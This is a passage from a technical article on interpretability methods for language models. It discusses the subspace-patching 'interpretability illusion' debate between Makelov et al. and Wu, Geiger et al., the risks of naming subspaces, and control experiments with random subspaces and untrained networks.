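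Suppose that x is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in the component along the diagonal of the first two units from a run where x is 5. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used variation in the first unit, which the output ignores, to activate the second, which was dormant. The third unit still holds the original 1, so the change in output could wrongly suggest that the network stores x along the patched diagonal.

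Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary, John and the store. They trained one direction in the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron and another in the residual stream, so that patching either would reverse the information about which name came first. The hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

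| What the researchers patched | Multilayer perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the ignored part is whatever three important attention heads do not read. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The direction in the multilayer perceptron loses most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer.

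### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that such results are facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They point out that natural variation in activations can include directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation can have a large ignored part.

They illustrate this with the small network, where everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, patching only the effective part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a direction the network really uses.

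However, the patch loses some of the effect only because the vector is shorter than one. The effective part has a squared length of 0.2, so the patch keeps exactly 20 per cent of the effect. Subspace patching uses directions of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5. The misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because the network has a single output, which depends on only one direction. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

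Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. Patching the direction in the multilayer perceptron changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They also note that the score in the table can be large when behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score by arguing that several components often share a signal, so a contribution too small to change the answer alone can still matter. In a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only transfer one answer.

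A successful patch shows only that a model can respond to a change in a subspace. To show that the model normally uses the subspace, researchers also need evidence that its contents vary across natural inputs and that later components read this variation. The evidence for the weekday circle is fairly good, since Engels and colleagues worked in the residual stream and replacing the whole activation had a similar effect to patching the circle alone. Unsupervised methods also have an advantage because they choose subspaces without using the output, so training doesn't reward them for combining a direction the model ignores with a dormant one.

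### Naming brings human categories back

An unsupervised search needs no categories, but researchers usually use them to test the result. Engels and colleagues recognised the weekday circle by looking at plots, then intervened on it using the number assigned to each day. They used the label "weekdays" to decide which prompts to write and which answers to count as correct.

A name for a subspace can seem right only because the tests were too narrow. "Time" would have seemed a good name for position on the ring if researchers had tried only phrases about early and late hours, but phrases about rain and dust made that name doubtful. Similarly, Feucht and colleagues used labelled months to train a subspace that transferred the answer in nearly every case after layer 18, so "month" would have been a reasonable name for its contents. They found that it held a number that could exceed 12 only when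 they patched it into ordinary addition.

It helps to treat a subspace's name as a prediction, choose it before the test, and include inputs and tasks that a rival name would explain better. Researchers can also test a subspace before naming it by swapping its contents between random inputs and measuring how much the whole output distribution changes. This shows whether the subspace affects the output, but not whether it has the effect its name implies.

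### What controls can rule out

Intervening on prompts that were not used to find the subspace guards against results that depend on particular words. Testing it on a different task is more demanding. In one such test, directions fitted to addition steered answers about months. But new prompts do not rule out dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues found that their misleading direction still had its effect with new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

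Intervening on random subspaces of equal rank tests whether any change of the same dimension would have the same effect. This control can be too weak. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random plane contains on average only 0.05 per cent of the squared length of a given change, so swapping its contents hardly moves the activation. The control should therefore match the size of the change as well as the rank. Gupta and colleagues did this when they compared steering along the ring with equally large steps in other directions. If a method picks the best of a thousand subspaces, it should be compared with the best of a thousand random ones.

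Another control is to run the search on a network that cannot contain the feature, as Geiger and colleagues did with untrained networks. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the multilayer perceptron with random numbers, they still found a direction, and it had an even stronger effect on GPT-2's behaviour.

Researchers can train a featurizer several times to check whether a subspace depends on the random starting point, which can determine whether a block-sparse featurizer keeps a feature whole or splits it. They should compare whole subspaces across runs, because the axes within each subspace are arbitrary. Agreement between runs rules out an accident of one run, but not a bias that all the runs share. It also doesn't show that the model uses the subspace. A circle produced by the statistics of text should appear in every run, even if the model never does calendar arithmetic.
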